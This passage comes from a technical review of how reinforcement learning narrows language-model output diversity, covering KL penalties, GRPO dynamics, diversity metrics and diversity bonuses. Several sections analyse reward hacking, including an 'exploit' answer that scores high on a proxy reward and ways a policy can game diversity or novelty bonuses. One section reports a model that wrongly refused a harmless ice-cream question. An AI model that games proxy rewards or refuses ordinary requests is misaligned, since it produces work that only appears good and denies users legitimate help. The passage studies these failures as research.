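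Here a limited policy has to give up variety to become accurate, and it does so as β falls. At β = 0.2, it gives 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. The other six correct sequences, which make up about 49% of the starting model's correct outputs, have almost disappeared. At β = 0.1, the policy gives 97% to 000 alone. Another policy of the same kind stays much closer to the starting model's mix, but it is correct only about 39% of the time.

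That limitation explains the loss of the six sequences, but not why 111 and 222 also disappear. The policy could have kept all three repeated sequences in their starting proportions. It would have been fully correct and closer to the starting model than a policy that always gives 000, so it would have scored higher at every β. Gradient ascent converged to a worse solution, so the narrowing in this example comes partly from training and partly from the limits of the policy.

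A similar limitation can make a 0/1 reward favour one method of solving a problem. Suppose two methods start out equally common, and one succeeds 95% of the time and the other 85%. If the policy can learn to avoid each method's failures, the optimum at low β splits the probability about 53:47. If it can only choose between the methods, the split depends on their average rewards, which differ by 0.1, and at β = 0.01 it is again 22,000 to 1.

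Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study strategies, which they define as groups of answers whose probabilities updates tend to raise or lower together. They prove that, even with a fixed KL penalty, the strategy with the highest reward ends up with nearly all the probability once its reward lead divided by the penalty coefficient β passes a finite threshold. The same holds for a penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

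### How the likelier answer pulls ahead

Training can also narrow the policy when the rewards are exactly equal and the policy could represent any mix. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected reward leads inevitably to a single outcome. They assume that the reward comes only at the end, that each outcome has its own adjustable number, and that training follows the exact average update in tiny steps. Under these assumptions, with p for an outcome's probability and A for its advantage,

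d/dt log( p₁ / p₂ ) = p₁A₁ − p₂A₂

Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, but if the policy produces one more often, that one gets the larger update. The policy then produces it even more often, so its next update is larger still relative to the other's.

To see how fast this happens, suppose that answer A starts with a probability of 50%, answer B with 10% and one wrong answer with 40%. A and B each earn a reward of 1, and the wrong answer earns 0. Solving the equations shows that the probabilities change during training as follows.

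| Share of wrong answers | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|
| 40% | 5 to 1 |
| 11% | 10 to 1 |
| 2.8% | 20 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 100 to 1 |

The ratio grows without limit but more and more slowly, because the advantage of A and B equals the share of wrong answers, which shrinks as the policy improves. Late in training, errors have to fall a hundredfold for the ratio to rise tenfold. The exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe would require an advantage that doesn't shrink. If training stops at 97% accuracy, the policy still gives B nearly 5% of the time, so in this model the collapse is inevitable only with unlimited training.

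In large groups, GRPO follows the same path at a different speed, because dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the whole average update by one number. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed GRPO's average behaviour and also found that the good answer with the highest starting probability eventually dominates. Random grading errors that affect all good answers equally change how quickly this happens but not which answer dominates, provided the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

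Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds with a KL penalty or entropy bonus "as long as the objective remains expected return", but adding either term changes the objective. A KL penalty pulls the ratio between the probabilities of equally good answers back towards its starting value, more strongly the further it has moved. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges in a similar one-step setting, the equally good answers end with their starting ratio.

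### Narrowing by chance

Real training uses sampled answers, which adds randomness. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers, A and B, half the time each. Every sampled answer earns a reward of 1, so without a baseline, each update makes the sampled answer more likely. With a step size of 0.1, one update changes the split from 50:50 to 52.5:47.5 in favour of whichever answer was sampled. Neither answer gains on average, but the split drifts at random over many updates. Once it gets close to 100:0, the less common answer is rarely sampled, so training rarely makes it more likely again.

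*Weight Ensembling* proves that when a task has several equally good answers and one bad one, REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty both converge to a single good answer with probability 1. With GRPO, this loss of diversity depends on groups that still contain a mistake, because groups whose answers all get the same reward give no gradient.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied planning as finding a path between two points in a network. Their theorem assumes that the model chooses the next point based only on its current position and destination, and that a valid path earns 1 and an invalid one earns 0, with no baseline or KL penalty. Under these assumptions, once invalid steps have zero probability, each further update on average brings the policy no closer to an even spread over the valid steps, and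 usually moves it further away.

One experiment used a one-layer transformer to find paths between pairs of points in a random network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, while the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling. The model eventually produced only one path per pair, and further training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs. A KL penalty preserved more paths but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

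The theorem requires that there be no baseline. With a baseline, as in GRPO, a policy that was always right would stop changing. With a bonus added, it would keep changing, because correct answers would still differ in reward.

These analyses either give each answer its own adjustable number or let the model learn each choice separately. In a large language model, making one answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on correct answers to competition problems. Answers that used the same method strengthened one another much more than answers that used different methods, which had a weak or negative effect on each other. The researchers prove that GRPO and two of its variants are therefore likely to concentrate on a single strategy for each prompt. The proof assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, and that the learning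 rate is small and the answers long, within ranges they consider typical. If the result holds in real training runs, models can lose whole methods as well as particular wordings.

### Telling the causes apart

A simple task allows a fairly clean comparison between the optimum and the result of training. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave both numbers the same reward if the format was right. They used KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03. All but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most ended on 1, which the starting model favoured.

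The optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can't explain any run that ended on 2. It could explain the runs that ended on 1 only if the starting model had almost never given 2. Training therefore seems to have caused much of the narrowing, even though the paper's title attributes it to the objective.

Training also reduced diversity in Sinha and colleagues' grid experiment. An agent could reach two equally rewarded end points, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. When trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the agent reached both early on, but by the end of training it went almost only to the first. With an entropy bonus over whole paths, the optimal policy would take all 42 paths equally often, and so reach the first end point 83% of the time. This explains a preference for the first end point, but not why the agent almost stopped reaching the second.

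Outputs can become more alike because of the objective or because of the training process. Without a KL penalty, the cause is clear in two cases. If all the good answers earn exactly the same reward, the objective doesn't favour any of them, so any narrowing comes from the training process. If a bonus gives some of them a higher reward, the objective itself causes narrowing, because the optimum contains only the answers that earn the most. On real tasks the two causes are harder to separate, since both usually favour answers that were already common.

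When training uses a penalty, a trainer can count two recognisable kinds of answer, such as algebraic and geometric proofs, before and after training. If the answers within each kind earn about the same reward, the formula predicts the final ratio between the two kinds. The calculation has to use the penalty that the code applies, which may be the reversed one. A final ratio far from the prediction suggests that the training process or the limits of the policy caused the difference. If repeated runs with other random seeds produce different winners, that suggests chance, because a narrow optimum should produce the same winner each time.

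## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training

Counting algebraic and geometric proofs works only if a trainer knows in advance which kinds of answer to look for. Most studies of trained language models use general measures of variety instead. The same model can appear to have gained variety by one measure and lost it by another.

### What the measures capture

| Measure | What raises the score | Main limitation |
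|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | New wording | New wording may repeat the same idea |
| Distance between sentence embeddings | Less similar meanings | The score doesn't show which ideas have gone |
| Vendi score | More separate groups of meanings | It usually relies on the same embeddings, so it shares their errors |
| Contradiction | Answers that contradict each other | Confusion raises it as much as real disagreement |
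| pass@k | A better chance of at least one correct answer in k | One correct method scores as well as ten |

The count of distinct word sequences includes sequences of one to five tokens and is adjusted for length, because longer texts contain more distinct sequences by chance. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, averaged over all pairs of answers to a prompt. It is 0 if all the answers have the same embedding and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

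The Vendi score turns the pairwise similarities into an effective number of different answers:

V = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The λ's are the eigenvalues of the similarity table after each entry is divided by the number of answers. If 16 answers form two unrelated groups of eight identical texts, two of the λ's are 0.5 and the rest are zero, which gives a score of 2. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and 16 unrelated ones score 16.

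The contradiction measure uses a classifier to estimate the probability that one answer implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is 1 minus the average amount by which the first probability exceeds the second. It is near 0 when the answers all imply one another and above 1 when they contradict one another more than they agree.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and always fails the rest has an average pass@16 of 50%, while a model with an even chance on every problem is also right half the time but has a pass@16 of nearly 100%. But a high pass@k can also come from guessing. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 20, a model that guesses at random has a 5% chance of being right on each attempt and a pass@64 of 96%.

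All of these measures except pass@k count varied mistakes as diversity. If a model gives the same correct answer eight times and eight unrelated wrong answers, its Vendi score is about 5.7. If training makes all 16 answers correct and identical, the score falls to 1, although the model has lost only wrong answers. To detect a harmful loss of diversity, researchers also have to compare the correct answers with one another.

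### An early finding about human feedback

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares two stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it on the scores of a reward model. The researchers used 7-billion-parameter models for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions, and sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs.

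RLHF made the models better at handling unfamiliar inputs, but it substantially reduced variety among answers to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues also took one answer to each of the 500 prompts and measured variety across them. That variety also fell on some measures, though by less, which suggests the models' answers to different prompts had become more alike.

Their reward included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, so a penalty of that size did not prevent the loss. But their comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't count any variety already lost in supervised fine-tuning.

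### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked output variety from the base model onwards. They studied 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, from the openly released Olmo 3 model family. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarisation and creative writing.

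Two of the lineages, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third was reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO, checkable rewards and no KL penalty. In a third lineage, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how much the average embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average distance.

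| Lineage | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep first drop in Think to its training data, about 2.3 million worked examples written by only two other models. The Instruct lineage started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety. Further training on answers from more sources restored some of that variety, reducing the loss to 38%. This is consistent with broader data helping to preserve variety, but the second round of training also differed in other ways.

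Reinforcement learning changed variety little on average, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct model lost variety at this stage equal to 37% of the base model's. That is more than half of the total loss behind the −5 average. The embedding distance had risen from 0.105 to 0.141 during DPO, and reinforcement learning cut it to 0.078, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%. Variety among the correct answers alone fell by almost the same amount, so removing errors does not explain the drop. Think's distance on these problems was only 0.052 before its last stage, so it had little variety left to lose.

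RL-Zero's 93% is also less reassuring than it looks, because these models improved much less. On GSM8K, the six RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One of them did learn to program, and about two-thirds of its answers on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, passed the tests, compared with under a fifth for the base model. Its embedding distance was slightly higher than the base model's overall (0.439 compared with 0.411), but lower among working programs (0.071 compared with 0.123).

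Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can partly reverse earlier narrowing. Their experiments can't test this, because they included no runs with a KL penalty for comparison.

### How much of the loss was only errors

The next table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on all answers and on correct answers only. IFEval tests instructions whose results a program can check, such as a required format, and MBPP is another set of short programming tasks. The last column shows the loss of variety among correct answers divided by the loss among all answers.

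| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was among broken programs, while on IFEval it was nearly all among acceptable answers. The paper's summary figures differ somewhat from these, most of all for MBPP, where it puts the genuine narrowing at 38%. The comparison requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, so the base model's figures come only from problems it solved at least twice, and there were few of these on HumanEval.

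Greater variety among correct answers goes along with a larger gain from majority voting, in which a model answers a question 16 times and the most common answer counts. Different lines of reasoning can then outvote a mistake. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a version of Think prevented from reasoning before it answered were both about 49% accurate. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 points for the Think model.

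Karouzos and colleagues ran Think without its reasoning to see whether variety would return. They conclude that it doesn't, and their results support this on most tasks, but not on summarisation. For Reddit posts, the embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, with a judge model preferring them to human-written references 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%.

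### More words, fewer stories

In creative writing there are no wrong answers to remove. The base model's stories for a given prompt had an average embedding distance of 0.54, and the final Think model's had 0.20. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective stories to 2.6. Yet the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a study that counted only words would have reported a large gain in variety. (Some of that rise may come from less repetition within each story, since repeated phrases also lower the score.)

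The judge model chose Think's and Instruct's stories over the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons, as expected without a reward for good writing. Contradiction scores barely changed for Think, from 1.16 to 1.12, so stories with similar embeddings could still describe incompatible events.

On questions about contested values, Think's embedding distance was 78% lower than the base model's, while its contradiction score stayed slightly above 1. Think may still have expressed different views in similar language, or it may have been inconsistent. None of the measures can distinguish these possibilities or show which views have disappeared.

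### Losing the ability to take the other side

A model that usually gives one view could still be useful to people who hold another if it can argue for their view when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training removes this ability too. They call a strong tendency to express one view by default "default collapse", and a declining ability to express another on request "steerability loss".

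The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individual choice and loyalty to a group. For each of six pairs of opposing values, they trained one copy of a model towards each value and tested both copies on new questions. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions to answer it in line with each of the two values.

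After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on essentially every question, and the share of steerable questions fell from 88% to 0.9%. Its success at identifying which answer matched a given value also fell, from 76% to 11%. This suggests that the model had mostly stopped distinguishing the two sides, rather than recognising the requested answer and not giving it.

The loss was much smaller when the model wrote its own answers. A judge rated how well these answers followed a request for the untrained side, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. The average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Some checkpoints that almost never chose the untrained option could still argue for it in their own words.

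The models could also regain this ability. When Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed models only to identify which answer matched which value, steerability rose to 95%, although the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. The questions in this extra training resembled the steering instructions, which may explain part of the recovery. Even so, the result shows that a narrow default and an inability to give other answers are separate problems. Measuring variety in answers to neutral prompts, as Karouzos and colleagues did, can't distinguish them.

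### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Researchers also disagree about whether the loss of variety reduces what a model can do. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards does not extend a model's reasoning beyond its base model's. Trained models do better on a single attempt, but base models overtake them when both get many attempts. On this view, training only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, and the model loses some rarer ones.

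Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls at large k but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. Training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one is correct and the true success rate is 1 in 8, pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Most updates in ordinary training are on problems like this, where they can't noticeably raise pass@256 but can still concentrate the policy on fewer solutions.

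Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on competition mathematics for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of the drop in pass@256 with almost no reduction in pass@1.

Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. The evidence for new abilities is weaker than it sounds, because a problem that a model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts will still show no success in 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some of the apparent gains and losses must therefore be luck.

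In a further, more convincing experiment, updating the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. This requires an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, can learn from a group of failures alone. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the higher the rate, the more it fell. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend the set of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, even though ordinary training often shrinks it. Some of the gain could still come from more varied guessing, since pass@k checks only the final answer.

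Narrowing on solved problems can also spread to unsolved ones. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers that models gave during reinforcement learning and found fewer than the base model gave, even on questions the models had not yet solved. Because the models had not found the right answer to those questions, giving fewer different answers lowered their chances of finding it.

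But less variety doesn't always mean a lower pass@k. On Olmo 3's geometry problems, pass@16 was 50.3% for the base model and 63.3% for the final Instruct model, which kept only about half of the base model's variety. Supervised fine-tuning had taught the Instruct model new material, but all six RL-Zero models also beat the base model, scoring from 51.6% to 57.8%. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the dispute, because a small gain in reliability can still outweigh a loss of rare solutions. The training recipe also matters, since pass@32 rose well above the base model's with the adaptive entropy bonus described earlier.

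### Changing only the KL coefficient

Measuring what a particular auxiliary term does to variety requires runs that differ only in that term's coefficient. Comparing training stages can't isolate this effect, because the data, the rewards and the algorithm all change between stages. Few studies of language models report such runs and also measure variety.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared KL coefficients of 0.05 and 0.075. The stronger penalty gave more varied outputs but lower quality scores. Raising the temperature used to sample training outputs from 0.8 to 1.0 also increased variety, but by less. The penalty's effect was in the same direction as in the image-generation results described earlier, but two nearby coefficients cannot show where the penalty stops helping.

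Dierking and colleagues tested a much wider range of penalty coefficients. They report the inverse of the coefficient, so larger values in their paper mean a weaker penalty. They trained Llama-3.1 on a reward model that favoured one side of each value dimension. The table shows how often the model chose that side on a neutral prompt after training. The average before training was 50%.

| KL coefficient | Trained side chosen |
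|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 92% |

A strong penalty almost completely prevented default collapse, partly because it left the reward with little effect. Steerability on multiple-choice questions also declined faster under weaker penalties. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability fell below 25% at a coefficient of 0.05 but stayed above 80% at a coefficient of 2, although default collapse was nearly complete at both.

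When the models trained by reinforcement learning wrote their own answers, a stronger penalty no longer protected steerability. The average rating for following instructions fell from 6.28 to 4.31 at a coefficient of 0.1, but only to 5.38 at 0.001. This may be because the penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two answer options and did nothing to stop the rest of the model's text from drifting. At a coefficient of 0.1, only 69% of its free-text answers were valid. Dierking and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between coefficients may be due to chance.

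*SuperHF* (2023) varied the KL coefficient in RLHF from 0 to 0.4 but measured only reward, which was highest at 0.2. When the paper's alternative training method was run without a KL penalty, the model gave nearly the same reply to almost every prompt designed to provoke harmful answers, and to some harmless ones. Asked how an ice cream machine works, it replied that the conversation violated community standards. Comparing answers to a single prompt could not distinguish this collapse from ordinary consistency.

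These sweeps did not measure variety among correct answers. The path-finding experiment described earlier did, and its result also favoured the KL penalty, but it used a very small model on an artificial task.

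## Rewarding variety directly, and how such rewards are gamed

A KL penalty can only preserve the variety that the reference model already has. An entropy bonus rewards randomness in individual tokens, whether or not it leads to a different answer. A trainer can instead reward differences between answers directly, but this requires a measure of difference, which the policy can game like any other proxy.

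### Comparing an answer with its siblings

The usual diversity bonus compares the answers in a group. The trainer samples n answers to one prompt, computes a distance d for each pair, and scores each answer by its average distance from the others:

Dᵢ = Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n − 1), summed over the other answers j

The distance may come from embeddings, or it may be 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they are identical. The trainer then either adds the score D to the task reward r, weighting D by a coefficient α (r + αD), or multiplies the two (r × D).

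Suppose eight answers are all correct, seven of them A and one B. With the 0/1 distance, each A differs from only one of the other seven and scores 0.14, while B scores 1. After group normalisation, B has an advantage of +2.47 and each A has −0.35. These values are the same whether the trainer adds the diversity score to the reward or multiplies the two, and whatever α is. The policy moves towards B until the two answers are about equally common.

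### A novelty bonus tested on mathematics

Some bonuses reward an answer for being unlikely rather than for differing from the other answers to the same prompt. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested one in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model only on logic puzzles, first by imitating another model's solutions and then by reinforcement learning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. They then tested the model on hard mathematics.

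Their reward for a correct answer was R + αz, with α = 0.1. To compute z, they measured how unlikely each token was under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and averaged this measure over the 100 least likely tokens. They then standardised this average among the correct answers to the same puzzle and clipped it to between −2 and 2. Wrong answers received no bonus. They used only 100 tokens because most of the roughly 25,000 tokens in an answer are predictable, so the average over all tokens hardly differs from one answer to the next.

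They first compared several bonuses in smaller runs, with two kinds of puzzle and shorter answers. The novelty bonus and an ordinary entropy bonus both peaked at a pass@32 of 28.0% on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 competition problems. The entropy run got worse after step 5, while the novelty run stayed stable to step 20. Two methods that added entropy to the advantages did much worse, at 17.0% and 14.0%. They report no small run without a bonus, so this comparison shows which bonus was steadier but not whether either one helped.

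At full scale, with four kinds of puzzle, training with the novelty bonus reached a pass@32 of 36.0%, compared with 29.0% for the same training without it and 23.0% before reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed (3.2% against 2.8%), as expected if the bonus mainly added variety. But the gain in pass@32 could be due to chance. Of the 25 problems that only one of the two trained models solved, the model trained with the bonus solved 16. If the two models were equally able, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The checkpoint was also the run's best on mathematics, which probably inflates the result. On an easier set of problems from the same benchmark, the bonus lowered pass@32 from 73.0% to 71.0%.

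The bonus also lowered accuracy on two of the four kinds of training puzzle, to 46.0% from 79.5% without it on one and to 47.0% from 57.0% on the other, though it raised accuracy on the remaining two. Normalisation may be partly responsible for the lower accuracy, because it scales even a small bonus up to full strength on puzzles that the model always solves.

Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's willingness to change course. Using a classifier to label passages of reasoning, they found that ordinary training cut backtracking by 80% and that the bonus restored it. But on the 16 problems that only the novelty model solved, just 3 of its 24 successful attempts contained the guessing and backtracking patterns they looked for. Those patterns were much rarer in failed attempts (8 of 488), but they can't account for most of the successes.

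Giving the variety bonus only to correct answers stops the policy from earning it with nonsense answers, but not from adding nonsense to its reasoning. A hundred strange tokens scattered among 25,000 would raise the variety score without changing the method, though a run of 15 steps may be too short for a policy to discover this.

### When a bad output counts as a different one

A broken output is usually unlike everything else in its group. Suppose seven good images are all 0.4 apart, and an eighth, ruined image is 1.0 away from each of them. The good images each score 0.49 for diversity, and the ruined one scores 1.0.

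*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in training image generators. Its method, DRIFT, measures distance with DreamSim, a network tuned to human judgements of visual similarity. Because noisy or low-quality images can get exaggerated diversity scores, DRIFT clips each score at an upper limit. It also normalises the task reward and the diversity reward separately before adding them. Clipping limits the diversity reward for a ruined image, but that reward is still at least as high as a good image's.

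DRIFT also excludes outliers from training. For each prompt, the model generates 16 images and trains only on a cluster of eight that resemble one another. In a separate test, training on these similar images instead of all 16 raised the diversity of the trained model's images from 0.47 to 0.58 and the reward from 0.54 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of images with extreme rewards, which would otherwise concentrate the policy too quickly.

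The next table shows results for the full method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The reward comes from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer.

| Training | Reward | DreamSim distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 |

DRIFT achieved a much higher reward than the KL penalty without losing more variety. Variety measured by DreamSim distance was 37% higher than with the KL penalty, but DRIFT trained on that distance. On the Vendi score, a measure of variety it did not train on, the difference was 3%. Both scores were far below the starting model's. The reward in the table is also the one the models trained on, so it can't show whether the images were better.

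### Adding and multiplying

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of combining a diversity score with the reward. Multiplying the two can rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose answer A is correct and earns a reward of 1, while answer C is wrong and earns 0. Under the 0/1 distance, a policy's average score is the sum of r(y)π(y)(1 − π(y)) over its answers. A policy that gives A 99% of the time and C otherwise scores 0.0099. A policy that gives each answer half the time scores 0.25, although it is right only half the time.

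Ordinary training follows this objective only approximately, because it treats each answer's diversity score as fixed and ignores how making one answer more common changes the scores of the others. They count this as a flaw because it biases the gradient, but here it does some good. In a group containing both A and C, the wrong answer, C, still earns zero and the correct answer, A, earns more, so the update favours A.

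This protection disappears when the trainer multiplies the group's average reward by the group's overall diversity. A wrong answer can then be rewarded for making the group more varied. With two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, the policy that maximises this reward for large groups gives C one time in nine, even though alternating between A and B would be varied and always right.

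Adding the diversity score makes the result depend on the relative scales of the two rewards. In the earlier example with four answers, A and B are equally good, C is mediocre and D is an exploit, with proxy rewards of 1, 1, 0.4 and 1.5. With the usual update and no KL penalty, training settles where every answer the model still gives has the same average total reward.

| Total reward | A | B | C | D (exploit) | True value |
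|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy × dissimilarity | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Proxy + 0.5 × dissimilarity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Proxy + 1 × dissimilarity | 17% | 17% | 0% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Proxy + 5 × dissimilarity | 25.5% | 25.5% | 13.5% | 35.5% | 0.56 |

A coefficient of 0.5 doesn't change the outcome, because D's lead in reward equals the most that A or B can gain from being rare. A coefficient of 5 makes the policy give the mediocre answer C more than an eighth of the time. The bonus limits the exploit, since D loses its diversity score as it becomes common. But even an enormous coefficient only spreads the policy evenly over all four answers, which gives it a true value of 0.6, below the 0.758 it had before training. A diversity bonus rewards good and bad alternatives alike, so the task reward is still needed to distinguish them.

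### Claims that the best policy stays the same

DRIFT comes with a theorem stating that its diversity bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the bonus is potential-based. An image generator starts from random noise x_T and removes the noise step by step until it reaches the finished image x₀. At each step, DRIFT adds γ times the diversity of the new state and subtracts the diversity of the old one. The sum over all steps is

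γᵀd(x₀) − d(x_T)

Liu and colleagues set the diversity of the initial noise to zero, which leaves γᵀd(x₀), a plain reward for an unusual final image. The invariance theorem instead requires the potential to be zero where the episode ends. Their proof omits this condition because they treat the finished image as if more steps followed it.

The bonus can change which image scores highest. Suppose two images have task rewards of 0.90 and 0.88 and diversity scores of 0.3 and 0.6. With a coefficient of 0.1 and γ = 1, their totals are 0.93 and 0.94, so the second image now scores higher. The clipping and separate normalisation take the method further from the form the theorem covers.

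The bonus can work because the theorem does not hold for it. If the bonus preserved the optimal policies, it would leave equally good answers tied and could not make the optimum more varied. It could only change the course of training. That might still help, since much narrowing happens during training. It would not help in GRPO with one reward for the whole output, because a truly potential-based bonus has no effect there.

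Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, make a similar claim about a weighted sum:

reward = δ × accuracy + (1 − δ) × diversity

The paper cites the original work on potential-based shaping, but its diversity reward is not a difference in potential between states. When two answers are equally accurate, the reward favours the one with the higher diversity score, so it changes which policy is optimal.

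The diversity reward also measures a different kind of variety, combining eight properties of a single text, such as vocabulary range, sentence lengths and use of function words. A policy could therefore maximise it by giving the same richly worded answer every time. This did not happen in the reported runs. On questions about opinions in different countries, pass@5 rose during training with the reward and fell without it. Adding the reward changed average accuracy across six tasks by −0.2 to +1.6 percentage points, depending on the model. An earlier attempt used an entropy term, but training broke down after about 70 steps.

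### Choosing the target first

A trainer can choose the distribution the policy should end with and derive the reward that leads to it, instead of adding a bonus and tuning its weight. GX-Chen and colleagues derive such a reward in the paper that showed how the KL penalty preserves the starting ratio between equally rewarded answers. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), aims to give every good answer the same probability.

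The trainer sets a threshold τ for a good answer and picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Answers below the threshold keep their reward. An answer y at or above it receives

R̄(y) = R(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

The added term offsets a good answer's rarity in the reference model. With a KL penalty, the optimal probability of y is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R̄(y)/β). Substituting the new reward gives π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β), which is the same for every good answer.

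In the four-answer example, A and B start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and both have a reward of 1. A is the anchor, so it keeps its reward. With β = 0.2, B receives 1 + 0.2 log 5, or about 1.32. The increase exactly cancels A's five-to-one lead, so the two answers are equally likely at the optimum.

But the threshold uses the proxy reward, so the exploit D also counts as good. MARA raises D's reward to 1.92 because D was 100 times rarer than A at the start.

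| Method | A | B | C | D (exploit) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 73.5% | 14.7% | 2.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 |
| MARA, β = 0.2 | 32.9% | 32.9% | 1.3% | 32.9% | 0.66 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.01 |
| MARA, β = 0.05 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.67 |

At β = 0.2, MARA by design removes the protection against D that the ordinary KL penalty provides. At β = 0.05, where that penalty fails, MARA still limits D to a third of the probability, because how far a reward exceeds the threshold makes no difference. If the grader had correctly given D a reward of 0, MARA at β = 0.2 would have given A and B 49% each. The method therefore suits tasks with a reliable checker.

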